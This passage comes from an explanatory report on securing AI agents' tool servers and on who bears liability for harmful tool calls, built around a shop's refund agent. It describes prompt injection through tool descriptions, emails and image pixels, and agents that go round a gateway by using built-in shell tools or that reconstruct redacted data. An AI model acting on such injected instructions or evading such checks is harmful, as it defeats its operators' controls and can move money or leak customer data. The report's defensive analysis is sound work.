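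Existing servers don't have these lists, so the researchers had language models write them from the code of 296 popular servers. According to the lists, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files. Most sandboxes would therefore have to allow at least one of these kinds of access.

The paper reports that the lists were 80.9% accurate, based on developers' replies. The researchers asked about 96 lists, but most developers never answered, and the figure seems to come from 21 replies, 17 of which accepted the list. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the generated lists matched theirs exactly. Most of the differences were permissions the models had left out. An omission may stop part of a server from working, but it doesn't give the server extra access.

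Bühler and colleagues then tested the sandbox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, partly stopped one, and didn't stop the other five. One of the eight was a map server whose code secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. The sandbox allowed connections only to Google's map service, so it blocked the connection to the attacker's address.

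One of the five was a time server. Its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments that the agent made through a different server. The sandbox had nothing to block, because the time server itself did nothing forbidden.

A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the hidden copies went out through Postmark, which the program had to reach anyway.

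Servers took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start in the sandbox, and operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average.

One weakness is that the container downloads and installs the server's package before the network restrictions take effect, so a malicious installation script could send out anything the container already holds. Another is that the restrictions rely on IP addresses that the container looks up only once, at the start. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) considers such rules insufficient because outside services change their addresses, and recommends rules based on domain names.

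Containers also share the operating system's kernel with the machine they run on, so a single kernel flaw can let malicious code escape. Podala Narasimha recommends a stronger barrier for untrusted code, such as a lightweight virtual machine, but reports no measurements.

The invoice server is unusually well suited to a sandbox, because formatting a document doesn't require the network or the shop's files. With both blocked, the program itself can't send customer details to its developer. But instructions in its description or in a credit note could still get the model to email those details out.

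### The invoice server, bad from the start or bad later

The table assumes each measure works as designed. The sandbox applies only if the shop runs the invoice server itself, and attestation applies only if the developer runs it remotely.

| Measure | Developer malicious from the start | Attacker takes over later |
|---|---|---|
| Official registry | Accepts the server, because the developer owns the name | Keeps the entry until someone finds and reports the malware |
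| Signed admission statement | Keeps the server out only if no trusted key holder will vouch for it | Remains valid |
| List of permitted tools | Blocks a false `refund_order`, but allows theft through `format_credit_note` | The same |
| Pinned description | Pins the poisoned text if the shop approved it | Reveals a new description, but not new code on a remote machine |
| Signed definition | Has a genuine signature | Exposes a forgery, unless the attacker has the key |
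| ACLE-MCP | Allows the malicious program if the developer sets the policy | Blocks changed code, unless the attacker controls the gate or the policy |
| Sandbox without network or files | Blocks direct theft, but not instructions to the model | The same |

Pinning and attestation compare the server with an earlier state, so they work better against a takeover than against a developer who was malicious from the start. In that case there is no trustworthy earlier state, and the shop depends on someone examining the code before approval or on limits that apply whatever the code does.

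### Sending less data

Checks at the host can't detect what a remote server does with data it was supposed to receive, so the shop can only decide in advance what to send.

For a credit note, it can send very little. Ordinary code in the host can replace the customer's name and address with labels such as "NAME_1", then put the real values into the finished document. The developer would receive the order lines and the refund amount but not the name or address, although an unusual order might still identify the customer.

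The mail server can't work this way, because it needs the real recipient and message. If a server can't work without sensitive data, the shop has to trust the provider or do without the server. Doing without the mail server would be hard, but the shop could replace the invoice server with its own template.

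## Dividing the checks between host and provider

The shop needs a payments company, so both organisations apply their own rules to every refund. The shop has to work out which rules to apply itself and which to leave to the payments company.

### When both sides must agree

If a call needs permission from both the host and the provider, it goes through only when both policies allow it, so neither side can authorize a call that the other forbids. If the shop mistakenly allows its agent to refund $5,000 a day, the payments company's cap of $2,000 still holds.

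Policies that set limits combine in a similar way. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), the combined policy takes the lower of two numeric limits, allows only the resources that both policies allow, and keeps every prohibition from either. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, restricts each session to permissions that fall within both parties' maximums.

The method is much older than AI agents. The access-control standard XACML has offered it as "deny-overrides" since the early 2000s, as Chernov (2026) notes in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*. Chernov also tested what gets through when only one side checks. The test used three datasets with their own conditions of use, such as having passed quality control, and four invented callers with separate policies.

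Of 184 requests, both policies allowed 12 and both refused 137. The dataset's policy alone refused 23, and the caller's alone refused 12. A system that checked only the caller's policy would have allowed those 23. Three of them depended on the dataset's current state, which the caller's policy had no access to. These proportions are a poor guide to real traffic, because Chernov wrote the callers' policies and deliberately included many requests that broke a rule.

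A second check is useful only for calls that the first would miss. If the shop's gateway and the payments server both verify only the token, an agent that follows malicious instructions in an email will pass both checks.

### A maximum set by the data's owner

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which applies two policies at a single checkpoint between the agent and the service that holds the data. The person responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can add a policy for it, but that policy can only restrict the agent further.

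Suppose the shop's order database lets agents read everything except card details. The delivery agent's builder adds a policy that limits the agent to open orders and hides prices. When the agent requests all orders, the checkpoint narrows the query to open ones, then deletes the prices from the reply before the model receives it. A builder's rule that allowed card details would have no effect, because only the owner policy can make a call eligible. The checkpoint can also hold a call until a person approves or rejects it.

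The paper proves that an agent's policy can't widen the owner's maximum, and that the order in which rules match doesn't affect the result. Both proofs hold only if every call passes through the checkpoint and the platform attaches the agent's identity outside the arguments that the model writes. If the model could write the identity itself, the delivery agent could pose as an agent without a policy of its own and receive the owner's full maximum. The proofs also can't show that the owner chose the right maximum.

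Redpanda Data, which developed OBPE, tested a simplified version on mock-ups of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The tests covered 71 tasks, four models and 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents with both the rules and OBPE. In the table, "security failure" means any of the three outcomes listed after it.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
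|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Final answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made the agents reveal less protected data in their answers but did little to keep that data from reaching them. When the researchers gave each family of similar tasks equal weight, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

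Part of the fall in completed tasks was intended, since the policy denied or held 12 of the 71 requests. But even when the policy narrowed a call and then allowed it, agents completed only 71.7% of tasks. Only five tasks needed no intervention, far too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

Removing a value from a reply doesn't stop an agent from working it out. In four trials with OBPE, the agent reconstructed a protected email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format, then included it in the final answer. In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden field and drew conclusions from the number of results.

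This arrangement suits a company whose data owners and agent builders trust the same checkpoint. The payments company is unlikely to hand its rules and ledger access to a checkpoint that the shop runs. The two companies will probably each keep their own checkpoint, so a refund will have to pass both.

### Gateways and checks on another machine

A gateway between the host and the tool servers lets the operator apply its rules to many agents in one place. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine, which decides whether to allow the call. The server that controls the underlying computing system then checks some of the same rules again. Podala Narasimha repeats these checks deliberately, because the gateway has more context and can refuse a call earlier, while agents can't bypass the server.

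Gateways also affect which tool text reaches the model. *GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven MCP gateways and found that those with a tool hierarchy resisted injected tool text much better than those with one flat list. The gateways with flat lists were faster and cheaper when there were few tools.

If the gateway's rules are stored on the agent's machine, an attacker who takes over that machine can change them. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the policy and the keys to a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. The gateway there also verifies which person is behind each call:

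1. The user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the conversation, the text, the time and a random number that works only once.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and records this message as the current one in the conversation.
3. When the agent wants to call a tool, the host sends the gateway the call and the identifier of the current message.
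4. The gateway applies the signer's permissions to the tool and its arguments, and counts the call towards a rate limit.

A message that merely claims to come from the shop's manager therefore doesn't get the manager's permissions. Kodathala tried three designs on nine cases based on an earlier study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while rules on arguments alone blocked four. In the other five, a stranger used a tool that the owner was entitled to use, and only the signature distinguished the two people. Kodathala wrote reduced versions of the rival designs for this test instead of running the original systems.

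Signatures don't protect the shop from the hostile email, because the staff member really did sign a request and the injected $60 refund uses the staff member's own permissions. Only a rule on the amount can stop it. Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks shows the same thing. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker because the recipients weren't on a list of known payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 100% to 80%.

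In Kodathala's trials with two agent applications, the model went round the gateway when the application's built-in shell, file and web tools were still on. It used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A program scans the application's settings and raises an alarm if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's.
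- The agent runs on a network whose only exit is the gateway.
- The gateway keeps the access keys and adds them to a call only after approving it.

With the third remedy, the agent's machine would never hold the shop's payments token, so a call that bypassed the gateway would reach the payments company without a valid token.

| Arrangement | Whom the shop has to trust | If a call goes round it |
|---|---|---|
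| Gateway on the agent's machine | Everything that can change files on that machine | The shop's rules don't apply, and only the provider's checks remain |
| aiAuthZ | The gateway's machine and the devices that hold users' keys | The same, unless the gateway holds the only payments token |
| OBPE | Whoever runs the checkpoint, the code that translates calls for it, and the owner who sets the maximum | The same, unless the checkpoint holds the only credential |
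| Check in the payments server | The payments company | The ledger's own rules are the last barrier |

A gateway on another machine must still get the $40 figure from a source that a compromised host can't alter, such as the shop's separate approval service.

### A label from the tool and a check before the payment

Some checks need code both where a tool returns its result and where a later call is about to run. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) designed such a check for instructions hidden inside images in *Agentic AI Defense*. Suppose the pixels of a logo in a customer's email signature encode an instruction to issue a refund. A text scanner would miss the instruction, which becomes readable only when one of the agent's tools decodes the image.

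The defence, *decode-time provenance binding*, labels the text at that moment:

1. When a decoding tool returns text, a trusted layer around the tools marks the text as untrusted. It signs the label with a secret key and gives the agent only a reference to the record.
2. The layer keeps its own account of which untrusted text has entered each agent's context, including text that one agent sends to another.
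3. Before a critical call, the layer traces where the arguments came from. It blocks the call if they depend on untrusted text or if untrusted text has entered the agent's context.

The signature stops a compromised agent from forging a "trusted" label and passing it to a checker in another system, which has no account of its own to consult. The layer's own account stops the agent from attaching a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file. When Yocam and colleagues switched off each part in turn, the corresponding attack succeeded.

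In another test, all 24 hidden instructions worked against an unprotected agent, 15 got past a keyword scanner, and none got past the new check. An ordinary tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24 as long as everything stayed within one system. The new check doesn't depend on the wording of the instruction, but it fails if the operator forgets to register a decoding tool or if agents exchange text by a route the check doesn't cover.

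A strict version also blocks useful work, as FIDES's rules do in a simple agent. Yocam and colleagues added an audited procedure for clearing a particular source, which raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 67% to 100%.

In the test, one trusted layer both creates and checks the labels. In the shop, the mail company might create the label and the payments company might check it. The design uses HMAC, so the two companies would have to share a key or, as with macaroons, switch to public-key signatures. They would also have to agree on a format and on what "untrusted" means.

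### One policy at four points

Even a single organisation may run the same policy in several places. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* tests whether the answers then agree. Its subject is Oathpost, a system that checks agents' calls at four points:

- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code;
- a gateway in front of an MCP server;
- a proxy for the agent's web traffic;
- a *hook*, which is a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

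All four query the same decision service. The study compared the last three with the wrapper on up to 1,540 test cases. "Not carried" means that the point, as used in the tests, couldn't pass something in the test case to the decision service.

| Point | Cases compared, all in agreement | Cases not carried | Of these, due only to the test adapters | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | 39.5 ms |
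| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 878 | 91.8 ms |
| Web proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 | 857 | 43.9 ms |

The decisions, reasons and audit records matched in all 1,865 comparisons. The tests also exposed one defect, which made the hook skip the decision service for a few inputs.

The hook didn't carry 1,188 cases, or 77% of the total. In 857 of them, the only cause was the test adapter, the code that fed cases to the hook. For example, the adapter didn't supply a network destination, although the hook can derive one for some tools. The hook itself couldn't carry the other 331 cases, about 21% of the total. Some of these depended on when a credential expires, which the hook has no way to report.

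The points can agree on a decision even when there is a fault. The study included 217 cases in which the points were deliberately made to drop a call's arguments. In 97 of them the decision did not change, and only comparing the recorded requests revealed the loss. In the shop, a gateway that loses the refund amount could appear to work until someone adds a rule about amounts.

The study tests one system, and Animesh Shaw built it, wrote the tests and carried out the study. The delays were measured on one laptop and include the time taken to write an audit record. Agreement was high largely because the four points share a decision service. It shows that they mostly translate calls correctly, but a shop and a payments company that write their rules separately would not have that shared service.

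### What double checking costs

When the host and the provider both check tool calls, each may leave a rule to the other. The shop might set no limit on amounts because it expects the payments company to have one, while the payments company considers amounts the shop's responsibility. Hosts are often wrong to assume that the provider has checked. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) cites a scan of 1,000 MCP servers in which 15% had flaws that let callers exhaust the server's resources.

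The host and provider can avoid this gap by writing down who enforces each rule and testing each check with the other switched off. Recording the results of both checks also helps. Chernov stores both verdicts together, including the conditions that passed, so a reader can see that both checks took place. If the host and provider were separate companies, they would more likely keep separate records and identify each call by a shared number.

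Copies of the same rule can also become inconsistent if the host and provider each maintain one. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes three teams that maintain the same limit in three places until an update reaches only two of them. It proposes generating all three copies from one file, which a host and provider can't easily do if they are separate companies.

If every call must pass both checks, a missed update at one of them can block good calls but doesn't let bad ones through. Suppose the shop and the payments company both limit refunds to $100. If the shop lowers its limit to $50 and the payments company doesn't, the shop's check still refuses an $80 refund. If the shop raises its limit to $150 and the payments company doesn't, the payments company refuses a $120 refund that the shop wanted to make.

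Mistaken refusals also add up. If the host and the provider each wrongly refuse 5% of good calls, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 90% of good calls (0.95 × 0.95) pass both checks.

Repeated prompts are another problem. A single $60 refund could trigger an approval prompt in the host, a request for wider permission in the browser and a message on the staff member's phone. The same person would answer all three with the same information, and would probably read each one less carefully. It seems better for the host to ask once and pass on evidence of the approval, such as a macaroon.

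Finally, a check may be unable to reach a decision. It *fails open* if it lets the call through and *fails closed* if it refuses. AEGIS, a gateway add-on that limits oversized requests to tool servers, fails open for tools it hasn't analysed, so calls to them skip the policy. Oathpost also fails open by default. Even when the operator has turned enforcement on, a call without a decision goes ahead and raises an alert.

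In Oathpost, an operator can set a rule that permits only certain network destinations. If a gateway doesn't report a call's destination, the decision service marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call, even if the rule doesn't permit that destination.

If two checks fail open and depend on the same decision service, one outage disables both. The shop should make refund checks fail closed, since staff can issue a refund later but may not be able to recover a wrong one. Failing open may be an acceptable risk for looking up a delivery date.

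### Who checks what in the shop

The table assigns each control to the side that has the necessary facts. Where the shop has the facts but an attacker might take over its host, both the shop and the payments company enforce the limit.

| Control | Where | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hide tools the agent doesn't need | Host | The shop knows the agent's job, and the host controls what the model receives |
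| Approve an ordinary refund | Host | The staff member and the complaint are on this side |
| Keep emailed details from the invoice developer | Host | Only the host can connect the email with the later call |
| Pin the invoice tool's description and confine its program | Host | The developer may be the attacker |
| Check the token and its audience | Provider | A caller with a stolen token can avoid the shop's host |
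| Check who owns the order and what the customer paid | Provider | The payments company has the records |
| Enforce the $2,000 daily cap | Provider | All three hosts' refunds arrive there, and it can check the total and record the refund in one step |
| Confirm an unusually large refund by phone | Provider | A compromised host could answer a prompt itself |
| Limit this refund to $40 | Both | The shop supplies the approved amount, and the payments company can enforce it even if the host is compromised |
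| Require approval once the day's refunds reach $500 | Both | The shop has the approvals, and the payments company has the total |
| Prevent duplicate refunds | Both | The host gives each refund a unique key, and the payments company remembers the keys it has processed |
| Label text decoded from customers' images | Both | The decoding tool can mark the text, and the host has to track where it goes |
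| Record each decision | Both | Each side knows only its own reasons |

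## Who is accountable when a tool call does harm

The shop and the payments company are both supposed to limit the refund on order 1182 to $40. If $60 goes out anyway, somebody has to bear the $20 loss. The customer who wrote the hostile email owes the money back, but an attacker may be impossible to find or not worth suing. The other parties then have to settle the loss among themselves.

### Power, duty, liability and evidence

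"Who is responsible?" can mean four different things, and each can have a different answer:

| Question | The $60 refund |
|---|---|
| Who had the power to prevent it? | The shop, by comparing the amount with the approval, and the payments company, by confirming it by phone |
| Who had a duty to prevent it? | Whoever had promised to make one of those checks, or had to make it by law |
| Who is legally liable? | Whoever has to pay under a contract or a court's ruling |
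| What evidence is there? | The approval, the call and the payment record, if somebody kept them |

A party that could prevent a harm doesn't always have a duty to do so. The payments company could phone the shop about every refund, but most merchants wouldn't want that. A party can also be liable without being at fault. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake, and a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. But a party that broke a promise may pay nothing if there is no evidence that it did.

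Surapani and colleagues set three conditions for every consequential action an agent takes. Someone must be able to trace the action to a person, the action must stay within what that person delegated, and the person must be able to contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three.

### Who could avoid the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, bear the loss. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

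Suppose injected refunds would cost the shop $3,000 a year if nobody did anything. The figures below are invented:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Shop staff check every refund twice | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| The payments company phones about every refund | $4,000 | $200 | $4,200 |
| The shop issues limited tokens and the payments company verifies them | $400 for the shop, $300 for the payments company | $100 | $800 |

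The cheapest precaution needs both companies, so neither alone is the cheapest avoider. If the shop bears all the losses, it has a reason to issue limited tokens, but they are useless until the payments company can verify them. The shop would also gain by paying the payments company to add verification, but a small merchant can rarely negotiate changes to a payments company's software. If the payments company bears the losses instead, it can require every merchant to use limited tokens, but the shop then has less reason to make sure its approval service issues them for the right amounts.

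The parties also don't have these figures. The shop doesn't know how often other merchants suffer injected refunds, and the payments company doesn't know how much staff time a second check takes. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a different test in 1972, under which the accountable party is the one best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. This test points to the payments company for account-wide caps, because it has loss figures from many merchants, and to the shop for deciding which tools its agent needs.

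However, liability can change what a party knows. If the payments company were liable for refunds above the approved amount, it would have a reason to ask for evidence of the approval. A provider's current lack of information is therefore a weak argument against making it liable if the host could easily supply that information.

### The case for each party

The host's maker can protect all its customers with one change, such as showing the full arguments of a call before asking for approval. It also decides what the model can do without approval. But it doesn't know that a staff member approved $40, and it often can't control which outside servers a customer adds.

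The operator makes that choice, sets the agent's policy and benefits from its work. Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the operator for similar reasons. The argument is weaker for faults inside a remote server, because the shop can't inspect the invoice developer's machine, and a small shop probably has nobody who could review the code anyway.

The tool provider controls the tool's code and often has the last chance to stop an irreversible action. It should be accountable for checks that need only its own records, such as whether an order belongs to the merchant asking for a refund. Holding the provider accountable for the user's purpose would be harsh, because it usually can't know that purpose. For example, GitHub's server couldn't distinguish a theft from a user's choice to publish part of a private project.

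A registry can protect many operators by removing one malicious package. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that nine of 11 registries accepted a malicious test entry from the company's researchers. But the maintainers of the official registry promise only to check names, and a free registry that had to pay for the harm done by every bad server would probably close or admit only large companies. It seems more reasonable to hold a registry responsible for doing the checks it advertises and for removing malware promptly once somebody reports it.

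The protocol's designers have the widest reach because developers copy their defaults. But they don't run anyone's servers, and according to MCP's specification, the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. There has been a public dispute over whether designers may leave that much to others.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A host starts a local tool server by running a command from its settings. MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking whether it starts a tool server. In April 2026, OX Security called this a critical design flaw, because anyone who can change the settings can run any command on the machine.

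The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an agent that lets users add a custom tool server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they entered an ordinary system command in place of a server. The application returned an error because no server had started, but the command had already run. OX Security says it ran commands on six live commercial platforms this way.

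OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the kits so that they would run only commands from a manifest or an approved list. That one change would protect every product built on them. The researchers argued that developers aren't security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find the same flaw. Fixing products one at a time was slow, and OX Security's list of ten affected products shows only three as patched.

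Anthropic declined and, according to OX Security, called the behaviour expected and said that checking the input was the developer's job. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with such connections.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position on local servers. Once a user starts a malicious server, it can run any code, so the protocol's software development kits don't try to protect the host from it. Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges has to isolate it themselves.

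The security company ARMO accepts that OX Security's research is real but objects to singling out MCP. Code editors and package managers have run commands from project files for years, often when a developer merely opens a folder or installs a package.

Anthropic's reply fits a code editor that asks its user before an agent changes the settings. It doesn't fit GPT Researcher, where the attacker enters the command directly and no other user has to approve a file change. OX Security also reports that attackers could take over the code editor Windsurf without any action by its user.

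But the proposed fix would protect less than OX Security claims. Upsonic, one of the ten products it examined, already had a list of approved commands, and the researchers got past it by passing harmful arguments to an approved command. A list in the official kits would have to restrict arguments too, and developers would still need a way to add their own servers.

Developers whose applications let strangers choose a command to run seem most clearly at fault. The protocol's designers could still have prevented many of these mistakes with a safer default, which would have taken much less total work than repairing every product separately. It is less clear who those designers are. OX Security addressed its demands to Anthropic, which had given the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation some months before.

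### What each side's log can prove

Suppose the shop says its host sent a request for $40, and the payments company says it received a request for $60. Each has a log that supports its version.

| Record | What it can help to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The host's log | The conversation, the approval and the call as sent | What the payments company did, and whether the shop edited the log |
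| The authorization server's log | Who approved access, for which client and scope | Who was holding the token when the call arrived |
| The payments company's log and ledger | The token, the amount received and the money paid | Why the agent asked, and whether anyone had approved |
| The invoice server's log | Whatever the developer chose to record | Whether the developer, or an attacker, kept a copy of the data |

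The NSA advises organisations to log every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Even if the two companies can match their entries for a call, they still have to decide which log to believe.

A signature on the call would help. MCP relies on an encrypted connection, which protects a message in transit but leaves neither side with a signed copy. The NSA recommends adding signatures, expiry times and replay protection to the messages. If the host signed each call with a private key that only it held, the payments company could produce the signed request for $60. The shop would then have to argue that someone had stolen its key or taken over its host.

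The refund macaroon works well as a check but is weaker evidence. The payments company holds the secret key and could have made a macaroon with a $60 limit itself, so the shop can't use the macaroon to prove to a court that it approved only $40. That proof requires a public-key signature, which the payments company can't forge.

Token passthrough, where the payments server forwards the shop's token to the ledger, can make logs misleading even if nobody has falsified them. The ledger may record the shop as the caller instead of the payments server, so a bug in the payments server that turned $40 into $60 would look like the shop's mistake. Model Context Protocol guidance warns that a tool server may also be unable to tell its clients apart when they use tokens meant for another service, because it may not be able to read them. An investigator would then have trouble identifying the caller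 at both the payments server and the ledger.

### Signed mandates and chained logs

*Mandato*, a gateway design from August 2026, tries to produce records that would stand up in a dispute. It has the person who delegates a task sign a *mandate*, modelled on the civil-law contract by which one person acts on another's behalf. A mandate for the shop's refund might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
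| Principal | The staff member, with a verified identity |
| Agent | The support agent, identified by its key and version |
| Permitted call | `refund_order`, with order equal to 1182 and amount no more than 40.00 |
| Oversight | "Auto", so a call that fits may run without another approval |
| Quota | $40 in total |
| Validity | Until 15:10 today |
| Delegation | None |
| Signature | The staff member's, over all the other fields |

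The gateway compares each call with the mandate. It permits the call, refuses it, or sends it to a person for confirmation, without using a language model to decide. It then records the time, the call, the mandate, the decision and the result of each test.

Each record also contains a hash that depends on the record before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the content of record *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the shop later changes a record, that record's hash and every hash after it no longer match. The shop could hide the change by recalculating the rest of the chain, so the gateway regularly sends a short summary of the log to an outside service, which signs it with the time. An auditor can then detect any later change to records logged before that time. If the service is qualified under EU rules, EU courts presume that the time is accurate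 and that the data hasn't changed since.

When a person approves an action that the gateway had refused or held for confirmation, Mandato adds a signed approval to the end of the log. It leaves the earlier entry unchanged, so a reader can see that the approval came later.

An operator can still remove records before the next timestamp, so timestamps have to be frequent. The log shows only what passed through the gateway, so it can prove that the shop sent the invoice server an address, but not what the server did with it. And a staff member's signature doesn't show that they read the mandate carefully.

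Mandato is still under construction. The design includes a plan to test, among other things, whether every call that reaches a tool server has a log entry, but there are no results. Courts may not treat a signed mandate as a legal act of delegation, but its signatures and timestamps could still be useful evidence.

### European law on suppliers and defective software

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement between a company that builds a high-risk AI system and any outside supplier whose tool or service the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's developer needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't specify who pays for harm. It also exempts suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, an exemption that would cover many MCP servers.

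These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A refund agent probably doesn't fall into either high-risk category, so the shop would have to negotiate such an agreement without relying on the Act.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with compensation and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

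The directive can also make a host's maker liable for a defective component from another company, if the maker controlled or agreed to its integration. A connector that the maker offers in its own directory could well meet this condition, but a server that a user adds by entering its address probably wouldn't. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming an attacker who exploited the defect.

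The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Missing logs could therefore hurt the company that failed to keep them, at least where it has no other way to show how its product behaved.

None of this helps the shop recover $20. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. The directive might help someone if a defective tool server deleted their family photos. The shop has to rely on its contracts and on national law.

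### Amazon and Perplexity

A provider might prefer to keep agents out altogether, as Amazon tried to do with Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't allowed in the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself as an agent, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store during the case.

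A Ninth Circuit appeals panel lifted that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2026). The federal law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission, and the panel found that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

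In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August ruling therefore stands, but it settled only the temporary order and sent the case back to the district court.

The ruling gives agents no general right to use a service. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in a claim for damages, and whether the answer would change if it had more control over the assistant.

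The result might also differ for many MCP hosts. If a company runs the host on its own servers and calls a tool server from there, its computers communicate directly with the provider's, so the panel's reasoning would be harder to apply. A provider that issues access tokens also has less need of an anti-hacking law, because it can refuse a client's token. Amazon's problem was that the assistant was using the customer's own browser and login.

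### Contracts and official guidance

Contracts will probably decide most disputes between businesses, and host companies use theirs to limit their liability for outside tools. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 stated that OpenAI isn't responsible for third-party services, which have their own terms. Such a clause can leave an operator with a claim only against the tool's developer, who may be unable to pay. But under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

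Governments have mostly addressed the organisations that deploy agents. Singapore's January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks these organisations to keep people meaningfully accountable for what agents do and to divide responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside suppliers. It also warns that people may approve too much because they have come to trust the system.

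Australia's cyber security agency and partner agencies in other countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in April 2026. It treats accountability as a separate risk, partly because agents' decisions and logs can be hard to follow. The guidance does not create legal liability, but a court could use it to judge whether an operator took reasonable care.

### Three cases in the shop

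Suppose first that the hostile email leads the agent to refund $60, the host sends the call with the shop's general token, and the payments company makes every check it has promised. The shop should bear the $20 loss, because it gave the agent a token without a $40 limit and had no check on the amount. It may have a claim against the host's maker if the maker had promised to enforce approved amounts.

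If the shop sent a token limited to $40 and the payments company had agreed to enforce the limit, the payments company owes the $20 instead. To prove this, the shop needs a signed copy of the approval and a record of the token it sent.

If a staff member clicked "approve" on the $60 prompt, that doesn't change much about how responsibility is divided between the companies, since the shop is normally responsible for what its staff do. Blaming that person would also do little to prevent the next loss, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

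In the second case, an attacker takes over the invoice developer's account and copies the customer details that the shop sends for credit notes. The developer had a duty to protect the account. The shop had a duty too, because it could have removed names and addresses before sending the orders. The shop can use its log to see whose details it sent and when, so it can warn the right customers. It can't tell from that log when the theft began, and the attacker may have altered the developer's log.

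If EU data-protection law applies, the shop can't simply refer its customers to the developer. The developer has to tell the shop about the breach without undue delay, and the shop usually has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. If both companies are at fault, a customer can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The host's maker bears little responsibility unless it recommended the invoice server as safe.

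In the last case, the payments company accidentally switches off the $2,000 daily cap during an update. Hostile emails then cause each of the shop's three hosts to refund $900 on an order the attacker placed, so $2,700 leaves the account. A working cap would have allowed the first two refunds and blocked the third. The missing cap caused $900 of the loss, and the shop's failure to stop the injected calls contributed to all of it.

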